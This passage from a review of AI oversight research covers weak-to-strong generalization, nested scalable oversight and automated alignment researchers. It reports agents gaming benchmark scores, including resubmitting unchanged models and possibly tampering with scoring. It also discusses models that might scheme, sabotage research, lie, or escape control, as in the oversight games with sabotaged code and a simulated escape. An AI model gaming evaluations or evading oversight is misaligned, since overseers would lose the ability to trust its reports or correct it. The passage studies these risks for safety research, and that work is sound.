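The student never trains on ground truth in these experiments, but the researchers used it to train the supervisors, to measure the results, and to check students' answers many times while developing their methods. Burns and colleagues disclosed this. To guard against choosing methods that happened to suit their test data, they set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets until late in the project.

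That precaution doesn't help a developer who has no correct answers. A different method worked best in each setting, and the confidence loss worked very well on language tasks but failed on preferences. The researchers could see this only because they could check the students' answers against correct ones. Someone supervising a superhuman model would have to choose a method for a new task without knowing which of the three settings the task most resembled.

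A listener at Burns's talk asked how anyone would know that a model had generalized as its human labelers intended. Burns suggested looking for other ways of generalizing that fit the same labels. If they lead to very different predictions on new questions, the labels don't determine what the model should learn, and people shouldn't trust the result. He left most of this to future work. This check would also need a way to find the alternatives, and several of them might lead to the same mistake.

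### Leike's "leap of faith"

Jan Leike, a co-author of the paper, acknowledged this weakness in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. Researchers can collect evidence that a method works on questions whose answers they know, and they may be able to check a few hard cases at great expense. For the rest, they have to take the "leap of faith" that Leike dislikes, and he thought this would be a natural moment for a superhuman model to turn on its overseers.

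He still saw several uses for the method that don't require the leap:

- Checking another method. Developers could train a model with scalable oversight, then grade it with a separate reward model that had generalized from human labels. A disagreement between the two would be a reason to investigate.
- Saving human effort. People with AI assistance could judge a small number of cases carefully, and a strong model could extend those judgments to the rest.
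- Catching lies. Developers could compare a model's claims with those of copies trained on human labels, with its answers under cross-examination and with evidence from its internal workings. Each additional check raises the level of ability a model would need to lie consistently.

Leike also proposed having a strong model generalize from human verdicts on debates. Lang, Huang and Li later tried combining the two approaches in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*.

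He thought an aligned AI researcher might need up to four orders of magnitude more effective pretraining compute than a human-level model. Plain weak-to-strong generalization might cover only one of the four, and the fact that evaluating is easier than generating might cover another one or two. Scalable oversight or other techniques would have to cover the rest. He called the total a rough educated guess. It is far below the seven orders of magnitude in the experiments, where students much larger than their supervisors could outperform them and still recover only a small part of the performance gap.

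Burns and colleagues listed further assumptions behind using the method on superhuman models. The pretrained model must not already have long-term goals that give it a reason to deceive its trainers. Concepts such as honesty must be natural enough to the model that weak labels can elicit them. The elicited concepts must also remain reliable when developers use them as a reward, or developers must need only a little training against them. The researchers did not test this last assumption in 2023. They measured how accurately the students predicted preferences, but did not train another model to earn high scores from the students.

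## Later tests and theory of weak-to-strong generalization

In the 2023 experiments, students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but Burns and colleagues did not explain why the gains differed so much from task to task. Later theoretical work gives conditions under which a student must improve on its supervisor, and these conditions also show which of the supervisor's mistakes the student will keep.

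### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, considered tasks where a model predicts a number, such as how soluble a molecule is. They defined error as the squared difference between the prediction and the true value, averaged over all cases, and proved that

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement,

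where disagreement is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's.

Suppose a weak teacher model estimates a dog's weight from three photos as 9, 12 and 12 kilograms. The dog weighs 10. The strong student recognizes the same dog in all three photos, so it can only learn one weight for all of them. The weight closest to the teacher's labels is their average, 11.

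| Squared difference between | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher and truth | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Student and teacher | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Student and truth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The student was never given the true weight, but its error is 3 − 2 = 1. It improved because it couldn't reproduce the teacher's inconsistency.

The proof is geometric. Among the predictions the student can learn, training picks the ones nearest to the teacher's labels. If the student can also learn the truth, then the teacher, the student and the truth form a triangle whose angle at the student is at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from teacher to truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

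The theorem allows the teacher to make any kind of mistake, but it makes three strong assumptions about the student. First, one of the functions the student can learn must give the true answers. Second, those functions must form a convex set, which means that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. This holds if developers train only the last layer of a pretrained network, but usually not if they train the whole network. Third, the student must find the best possible fit to unlimited data. A second theorem relaxes the first and third assumptions by adding error terms. The term for limited data shrinks with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving it takes 16 times as many examples.

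In tests on predicting the properties of molecules, the gain was close to the disagreement, but the error terms still mattered. On two of the three datasets, the teacher's error minus the disagreement was negative for some teachers, and a student's squared error can't be negative. The student with the lowest value of this difference was the best student on two datasets but not on the third.

Developers can measure disagreement without correct answers, which makes the result attractive for oversight. But disagreement indicates improvement only if the student is the better model, so its size alone doesn't show whether accuracy rose or fell. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two networks' roles, the disagreement matched the loss in accuracy. The same thing happened without a swap when both networks had little pretraining data, because the larger one had learned worse representations.

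Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to classification, where a model chooses among categories. They also weakened the convexity assumption by combining several strong models, which introduces an error term that shrinks to zero as the number of models grows.

### Labels that conflict with similar examples

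Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explained the student's improvement differently. Their teacher was a crude rule that labeled a film review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible" and negative if it appeared less often. If the counts were equal, the rule gave no label.

The rule would label "an incredible waste of time" positive. A student that only counted words could copy the rule exactly and learn nothing else. A student built on a pretrained language model tends to give paraphrases the same label, so to copy this mistake it would also have to label "a horrible waste of time" positive. The rule correctly labels that phrase negative, so copying the mistake makes the student fit the other labels worse. Because the student tends to label similar phrases alike, it can also classify reviews that contain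 neither "incredible" nor "horrible".

For a student that always gives paraphrases the same answer, one version of the bound is

student's error ≤ disagreement + α × (1 − 1.5c).

Disagreement is now the share of labels on which student and teacher differ, and α is the teacher's error rate. c measures how closely paraphrases connect correctly labeled reviews to mislabeled ones. If c is 0.8, for example, any half of the correctly labeled reviews has paraphrases among at least 40% of the mislabeled ones. Rearranging the formula shows that the student is sure to beat the teacher if their disagreement is below 1.5 × c × α.

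| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error, α | 11% | 33% |
| Measured c | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Disagreement | 12% | 29% |
| Limit for a sure improvement | 14% | 25% |
| Student's error | 4% | 35% |
| Student's error where the rule gave no label | 16% | 29% |

The student corrected many of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews but none overall on positive ones, as the limits suggest. However, Lang and colleagues could measure c only approximately, and they needed correct labels to measure both c and α, so a developer without such labels couldn't fill in this table.

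Disagreement with the teacher counts against the student here, because a student that departs from a yes-or-no label may be making a new mistake. It counts in the student's favor in Charikar's bound, whose assumptions ensure that every departure from the teacher's numbers moves the student toward the truth.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on this analysis and attributes the gains to "overlap" examples, which contain both an easy pattern the teacher can use and a harder one that only the student can learn. The teacher labels these examples using the easy pattern, and the student can then learn to associate the labels with the harder pattern.

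### When the teacher is consistently wrong

If the weak model estimates 12 kilograms for all three photos of the dog, the student learns to predict 12. Its disagreement with the weak model and its gain over it are then both zero. Even in the original example, the student kept the weak model's average overestimate of one kilogram and lost only the variation around it.

The same applies to the film reviews. Suppose a teacher mistakes all sarcasm for praise. Paraphrases of a sarcastic review are usually sarcastic too, so the review has few correctly labeled neighbors to contradict the mistake.

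Both theories therefore predict that students will correct a supervisor's erratic errors but keep consistent ones that they can represent. This fits the 2023 experiment in which students hardly outperformed supervisors whose answers they could reproduce. It is also a problem for human supervision, because people's errors are often systematic. A more capable student may be better able to represent the truth, but it can also represent more of its supervisor's mistakes.

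### Models with the same blind spots

Two models can be equally accurate but fail on different questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) studied how much such differences matter.

Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and make independent mistakes. By chance, they will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). If they actually match on 91%, their similarity is

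(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

Goel and colleagues refined this older measure to distinguish between different wrong answers and to take the models' confidence into account.

Researchers trained 12 teacher-student pairs on 15 of the language tasks from the 2023 study, using the confidence loss. Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes overlapped less with the teacher's. The correlation between this overlap and the gain was −0.85, but it fell to −0.35 once they controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

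Burns and colleagues described weak labels as bringing out what the student already knew, but Goel and colleagues think the student also learns from the teacher. On questions that the teacher got right and the ceiling model got wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time. Some of those answers could be lucky guesses, since these were yes-or-no questions. But if students can learn from their teachers, the usual ceiling is too low.

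| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong model before training | 75.1% |
| Weak teacher | 79.2% |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Usual ceiling, trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Estimated ceiling if the student also used all the teacher's knowledge | 89.2% |

On these averages, the student recovered 46% of the gap to the usual ceiling but only 33% of the gap to the higher one.

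The researchers then compared the mistakes of 130 language models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this trend continues, a model will have less to learn from another model's labels, and several AI overseers may miss the same error. But the researchers compared models of similar accuracy, so the result doesn't directly show what happens when a weak model teaches a far stronger one.

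Similarity also biased models that graded other models' answers. Qwen2.5-72B judged a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model right 67% of the time. But the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%. Across nine judges, models got higher grades when their mistakes were more like the judge's, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

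### Mistakes where the teacher can't see them

An average can also hide which cases a student gets wrong. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) had weak models teach stronger ones to prefer harmless responses while a second objective conflicted with that goal. In one version, the student also trained on examples of helpful responses. The researchers expected some loss of harmlessness and wanted to know whether it would occur where the teacher could notice it.

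In almost all experiments, some of the loss occurred in cases that the strong model could handle but the weak one couldn't. The share of the loss from these cases grew with the capability gap between the models. Putting a model of intermediate size between the two helped only partly.

Yang and colleagues call this deception, a stronger word than the experiment requires. A teacher that is unsure about a case gives it a label near 50%, which does little to counteract a competing objective. The student could therefore end up with this pattern of mistakes without aiming to mislead anyone. Either way, a developer who checked the student only on cases the teacher understood would overestimate how harmless it was.

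### Easy questions and hard ones

Developers could also avoid wrong labels by training only on questions people can answer correctly. In the 2023 chess experiment, this didn't help on the hardest puzzles. Peter Hase and colleagues got more encouraging results in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024). They trained open models of up to 70 billion parameters on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. The questions ranged from third-grade science to college-level science and mathematics. Training on easy questions often worked about as well as training on hard ones. It could even work better, since labels for hard questions cost more and contain more errors.

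The hard questions were hard for schoolchildren, though, and people had written plenty about the answers. Like the results on the 2023 language tasks, these results may therefore partly reflect pretraining leakage, and are weak evidence about questions beyond human knowledge.

### Is it an alignment technique?

*Is weak to strong generalization an alignment technique* raised the question in its title in 2025. The term "weak-to-strong generalization" describes a result, in which a student model outperforms its teacher. Any developer who trains a model on imperfect human labels already hopes for that result, so calling it a technique gives them nothing new to do.

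Researchers have used the experiment to develop specific training techniques, such as the confidence loss. These techniques count as alignment methods only if they still work when the labels contain consistent human errors, and the theory gives little reason to expect that.

One way around this problem is to improve the labels first. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (a different team from the one that studied film reviews) had copies of a strong model argue for competing answers. They trained several weak models on correct labels, with these arguments as additional input, and then used the weak models together to label new examples for the strong model. On the language tasks from the 2023 study, strong models trained on the resulting labels did better than those trained on ordinary weak labels.

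This is close to the mixture of strategies that Radhakrishnan and Leike had recommended, and it has requirements from both strategies. The weak model must be able to learn something from the arguments, which rules out very weak supervisors, and it still needs correct labels to learn how to judge those arguments.

### Transferring an improvement

Learning from a small teacher can also make a stronger student worse. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a student that scored 56.7% on a mathematics competition fell to roughly 50% when it learned to imitate a smaller model that scored 51.3%.

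Their method transfers only what the small model gained from reinforcement learning. They compare the small model before and after that training. For each token the student might write, the reward is

log(probability after training) − log(probability before training).

If training raised the small model's probability of a token from 20% to 40%, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. If training made the token less likely, the reward is negative. A penalty keeps the student from moving too far from its original behavior. With rewards from the same small model, the student from the example improved from 56.7% to 63.1%, and a stronger student improved from 72.5% to 77.6%.

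The method saves computation by running the compute-intensive reinforcement learning on a small model. The small model gets its ground truth from problems whose answers software can check, so the method doesn't address supervision where nobody can check the answers.

### Nine Claude agents

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents looked for better weak-to-strong methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 separate workspaces, a shared forum, code storage and access to a scoring server. The agents proposed ideas and ran experiments without a prescribed workflow.

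The task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

The comparison somewhat favors the agents. They worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight hours a day would have put in about 112. The agents were also free to invent new methods, while the people were adjusting known ones. Still, a rise from 0.23 to 0.97 is too large to dismiss for these reasons.

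Wen and colleagues describe several of the methods the agents found:

| Method | What it did | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency search | Gave more weight to labels that matched a signal inside the student, then favored judgments that stayed consistent when the two responses changed places | 0.93 |
| Label correction | Estimated how likely each weak label was to be wrong and combined it with the strong model's own opinion | 0.78 |
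| Overlap density | Kept the half of the examples whose labels best fit the student's own sense of which examples are similar | 0.75 |
| Curriculum | Trained first on labels the teacher was confident about | 0.68 |
| Learnability | Trusted a label less if the student had trouble learning from it | 0.62 |

Wen and colleagues call overlap density "alien", although *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* had made overlap central to its explanation in 2024. The methods near the top of the table rely heavily on the strong model's predictions or internal representations, much as the confidence loss does, so they should work best where the strong model is already mostly right.

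Giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point helped a lot. Without one, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, though their best PGR was still almost three times the human result, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The researchers disqualified the entries that gamed the score.

The researchers next applied two of the best methods to new tasks, adjusting only their settings. The best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code, about twice the human result. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. It relied on the strong model's untrained judgments, which were much poorer for code.

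Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They identify the method as label correction, which had scored 0.78, so the trial doesn't show whether the method that scored 0.97 would have worked on Sonnet 4. Anthropic's summary nevertheless calls the tested method the agents' most effective, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* likewise reported that the winning method had failed in production.

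The trial is still discouraging, because Sonnet 4's base model had only weak preferences between the paired responses, too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to draw out what the model knew, since they asked it only for a one-token choice between A and B. They had not yet let it reason before choosing.

### What a high PGR shows

Researchers need correct labels to calculate PGR, so they can calculate it only on tasks where a developer could have trained the strong model on those labels.

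In the April experiment, the labels also influenced the search for a method. The agents never had the labels in their workspaces, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and received a PGR each time. After hundreds of hours of selecting methods this way, part of a method's score may be specific to that test set. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence, because the agents had developed the methods on chat responses.

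PGR also depends on the ceiling, which may be too low if Goel and colleagues are right. When the task is judging chat responses, as in the 2023 reward-modeling test, the "correct" labels are only people's preferences.

Anthropic hopes that a method that works across many subjects could later help train AI researchers on tasks that are hard to grade. But choosing a method by its scores on tasks with known answers is risky. The runner-up in the April experiment did well on chat responses and mathematics but failed on code, and a developer without correct labels for code would have had no warning of that failure.

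## Using each generation of models to supervise the next

In iterated amplification, each new model helped a person supervise its successor. Few researchers still split up questions as Christiano proposed, but the plan to use each model to help supervise the next survives. People would start with a model they trust and use it to help align a somewhat more capable one. If that worked, the new model would become the trusted helper for the next round. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls this nested scalable oversight.

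### Many small steps or one large one

A slightly stronger model should be easier to supervise than a much stronger one, and a chain of intermediate models did help in the 2023 chess experiments. But each extra step can also fail, as in the long chains of subquestions in amplification. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, they all succeed with probability pⁿ. With ten steps at 90% each, the probability that all succeed is about 35%.

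Smaller steps therefore pay off only if they make each step safe enough to outweigh the added chances to fail. Engels and colleagues model this with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If the overseer has rating O and the supervised model has rating S, the overseer succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((S − O)/400)).

A supervised model rated 400 points higher loses to its overseer about 9% of the time.

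Suppose developers want to reach a model 800 points above the one they trust, and extra ability helps overseers and their opponents equally. The table compares a task that favors neither side with one that gives the overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent.

| Number of steps | Overseer has the advantage | Neither side has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
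| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

With four steps, each new model is 200 points more capable than its overseer. On the first task, the overseer's advantage more than makes up for this gap, and it succeeds 76% of the time at each step. Beyond four steps, the added chances to fail outweigh the gain in safety from smaller steps. On the neutral task, the stronger model is more likely to win at every step, so adding steps only lowers the overall chance of success.

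Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best on a neutral task of this kind. As the overseer's advantage grows very large, the best number of steps approaches one for about every 174 points. In some favorable cases, several steps raise the estimated chance of success from about 5% to about 95%.

### Ratings from four games

Engels and colleagues had language models play four games to find out which kind of task real oversight resembles. The games were Mafia, a party game of hidden identities; a debate before a judge, who acted as the overseer; a search for sabotage in computer code; and a simulated escape by an AI system. In each, one side tried to defeat oversight and the other tried to prevent this. The researchers used the win rates to give each model one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, then compared these with the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, a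 website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers.

Greater general ability helped overseers more than their opponents in Mafia, and it hardly helped the opponents at all in the debate and the escape game. In the code game, saboteurs gained much more than inspectors because their sabotage worked more often, though they were no better at hiding it.

The researchers used these trends to estimate how often a chain of overseers would succeed against a model rated 400 points higher in general ability than the first overseer. The estimates assume the chain has the best number of steps for each game.

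| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap | Best number of steps as the gap widens |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | Rises |
| Debate | 51.7% | Rises |
| Sabotaged code | 10.0% | Two over a middle range, then one |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% | Rises |

Debate's 51.7% success rate was the highest, but it is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by flipping a coin. Success generally fell further as the gap widened. By comparison, Engels and colleagues cite a US safety standard for nuclear reactors that limits core damage to less than once per 10,000 years of operation.

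The estimates are not forecasts, because the researchers tested only single steps and multiplied the results instead of running a whole chain. The games were also simple, and the opponents tried to defeat oversight because they were instructed to. The steps may not be independent either, since a later model might repair an earlier one's mistake, or related models might all miss the same one. The more useful result is the condition for success, which is that oversight favors the overseer at equal ability and that extra ability helps overseers more than their opponents. Developers should look for forms of oversight that meet this condition.

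### OpenAI's Superalignment plan

OpenAI made this kind of iteration its official plan in July 2023, when it announced the Superalignment team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team had four years to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

Leike explained the plan to Filan that summer. The team would build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, make sure it was trustworthy, and hand over as much of the work as possible, rather than try to align a superintelligence themselves. The automated researcher would start by working out how to align the next version of itself, which could then take on a harder version of the problem. Leike expected people to keep some control even after they could no longer follow everything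 the systems did.

He thought an AI that did useful research could be safer than one sold as a commercial product. Developers could give it small, well-defined tasks, such as suggesting a follow-up experiment to a paper, so it would not need long-term goals. It also would not have to compete with other companies' products, so developers could accept a less capable system in exchange for safety.

Filan objected that a system able to do this work would have to be creative, good at planning and knowledgeable about how AI systems go wrong, so building one safely might already require solving most of the problem. Leike replied that this was an empirical question. Developers could measure how good a model was at dangerous things, such as lying consistently or copying itself out of the company's computers, and compare that with how useful it was for research. That answer works only if the useful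 abilities arrive far enough ahead of the dangerous ones, and he agreed that the order is hard to predict.

In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike guessed that his target of up to four orders of magnitude more compute than human level might correspond to two or three rounds of recursive reward modeling. Each round would then have to cover a roughly 20- to 100-fold increase in compute. He placed superintelligence more than ten orders of magnitude beyond human level and left the work of aligning it to the automated researchers.

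Leike called these figures mostly illustrative, with sizable error bars. Models' skills are so uneven that a model matching human researchers at every relevant task may be far better than them at many, and may be more than four orders of magnitude away.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year into its four-year project, after Sutskever and Leike left the company. The team had published its weak-to-strong results by then but had not built an automated researcher that could test the plan. Anthropic, where Leike now works, has since run some of the experiments closest to that plan.

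### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, agents searched for better weak-to-strong methods. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the more practical task of looking for ways to train ten kinds of bad behavior out of small open models. The behaviors included deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

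For each behavior, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods and tried each one by training a model for about half an hour. Each attempt received a score based on several public tests, but the agents did not see the questions. The researchers rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. The first version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the distance to a perfect score. The agents were least successful at reducing agreement with users and most successful at reducing reward hacking. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which is closer to what the experiment supports.

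The improvements carried over to a test hidden from the agents and to models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents optimized for only one test, the result did not generalize.

The agents also competed against 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven behaviors for which people submitted ideas. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' best method came from roughly 150 attempts.

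A smaller experiment in the same study comes closer to nested oversight. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap on an automated audit covering all ten behaviors. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

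This is encouraging evidence that a weaker model can do useful alignment work on a stronger one. It is much weaker evidence that a model can supervise its successor, because the audit determined which solutions worked, and Sonnet 5 did not have to judge whether Opus 4.8 was aligned. Sonnet 5 had also optimized against that audit, so the 65% may overstate its success. The capability gap was narrow, with the models scoring 156 and 158 on a general capability index from the research group Epoch AI. The result also covers only one step, since nobody used the newly trained model to align another.

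Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on harder cases. Some failures have no test yet. Others may appear only when a model works on its own for days, so each experiment would take far longer than half an hour. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. They weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring itself.

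### Errors that build up over generations

A training step that looks safe once can also be unsafe when repeated. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that aligned models can become misaligned when developers repeatedly train them on their own outputs, even if the first outputs are safe. The researchers have only an initial hypothesis about the cause. The result matters for Anthropic's approach because 74% of the agents' methods in the August study drew on the target model's own outputs. The study tested those methods after one round of training, so it doesn't show whether the same drift would appear over many rounds.

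*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, recommends testing every generation afresh because a new model may apply different standards when it helps choose its successor. The survey treats it as an open question whether safeguards last over long sequences of updates.

Testing each generation helps only if people can interpret the tests. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, including Irving and Pfau, consider a sequence in which Agent 0 gathers evidence that Agent 1 is not secretly pursuing its own goals, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on. They argue that even if Agent 0 is honest, people could still end up deploying a misaligned system.

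Training for people's approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers miss, as with the programs that fooled the students in Wen's study. Agents may also make mistakes no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under study that it is being tested.

Individually sound results can also mislead when combined. Suppose a new model initially seems as likely to be scheming as honest, and ten papers each report a reassuring result that is twice as likely if the model is honest. If the papers are independent, the odds of honesty become 2¹⁰ to 1, which leaves about a 0.1% chance of scheming. But if all ten repeat the same evidence under one shared assumption, they count as a single paper, and the chance is still 33%. Agents with the same training are especially likely to produce such papers. The same mistake could badly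 inflate any estimate of p, the chance that one step of oversight succeeds.

In science, later experiments usually expose such errors. The institute's researchers doubt that alignment researchers can rely on this, since people may deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. If the next model will also do alignment research, each assessment has to cover both whether the model is honest and whether people will be able to judge its work.

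### Research that is hard to evaluate

This is more serious for some kinds of research than for others. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), distinguishes work that raises a numerical score, ordinary empirical science, and conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. He is fairly optimistic about automating the first two, because experiments and mathematics have a good record of settling disagreements, much better than that of philosophy or forecasts about the distant future.

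Some alignment research is conceptual in this sense, such as judging a safety strategy before anyone can test it. Carlsmith gives the original 2018 papers on amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling as examples. He doubts that AI assistance can always make up for missing expertise. A large team of ordinary online workers would probably struggle to evaluate new string theory research, even if they split the task and listened to AI systems debate it.

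Carlsmith still thinks there is a real chance of success. The automated researchers only need to match the best human experts, so people would not have to evaluate vastly superhuman work at the start. Companies that want to automate biology or product design face similar problems and have a strong financial reason to solve them. Most importantly, he expects automated empirical research to help with conceptual research. Agents could run huge numbers of experiments on scalable oversight, how training generalizes and what happens inside models, and people could use the resulting tools to judge arguments they can't test directly. He suspects that building a trustworthy automated researcher mainly takes more of the empirical work already under way.

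His hopes depend on other fields solving their evaluation problems soon enough to help, which may not happen. They also depend on models being honest, since a scheming model could sabotage its research or withhold its best ideas.

A reader's comment under *Can we safely automate alignment research?* raised the deeper objection that capabilities research might be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on automating alignment. Developers can ultimately measure progress in capabilities by something like revenue, and they can try again after a failure, whereas alignment depends on fallible human judgment and may not allow a second attempt.

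Leike's experience offers some support for the optimists. He says he probably wouldn't have thought of weak-to-strong generalization himself, but once Collin Burns proposed it, the team quickly saw that it was worth pursuing. But recognizing a promising idea is easier than confirming that a finished solution is safe, and a chain of models would need that confirmation at every step.

Both of Anthropic's 2026 studies gave the agents a score to raise, so the studies support the least doubtful part of Carlsmith's argument. To test the harder part, the institute's researchers suggest a form of sandwiching on research judgments, or giving agents problems that people solved only after the agents' training data ended.
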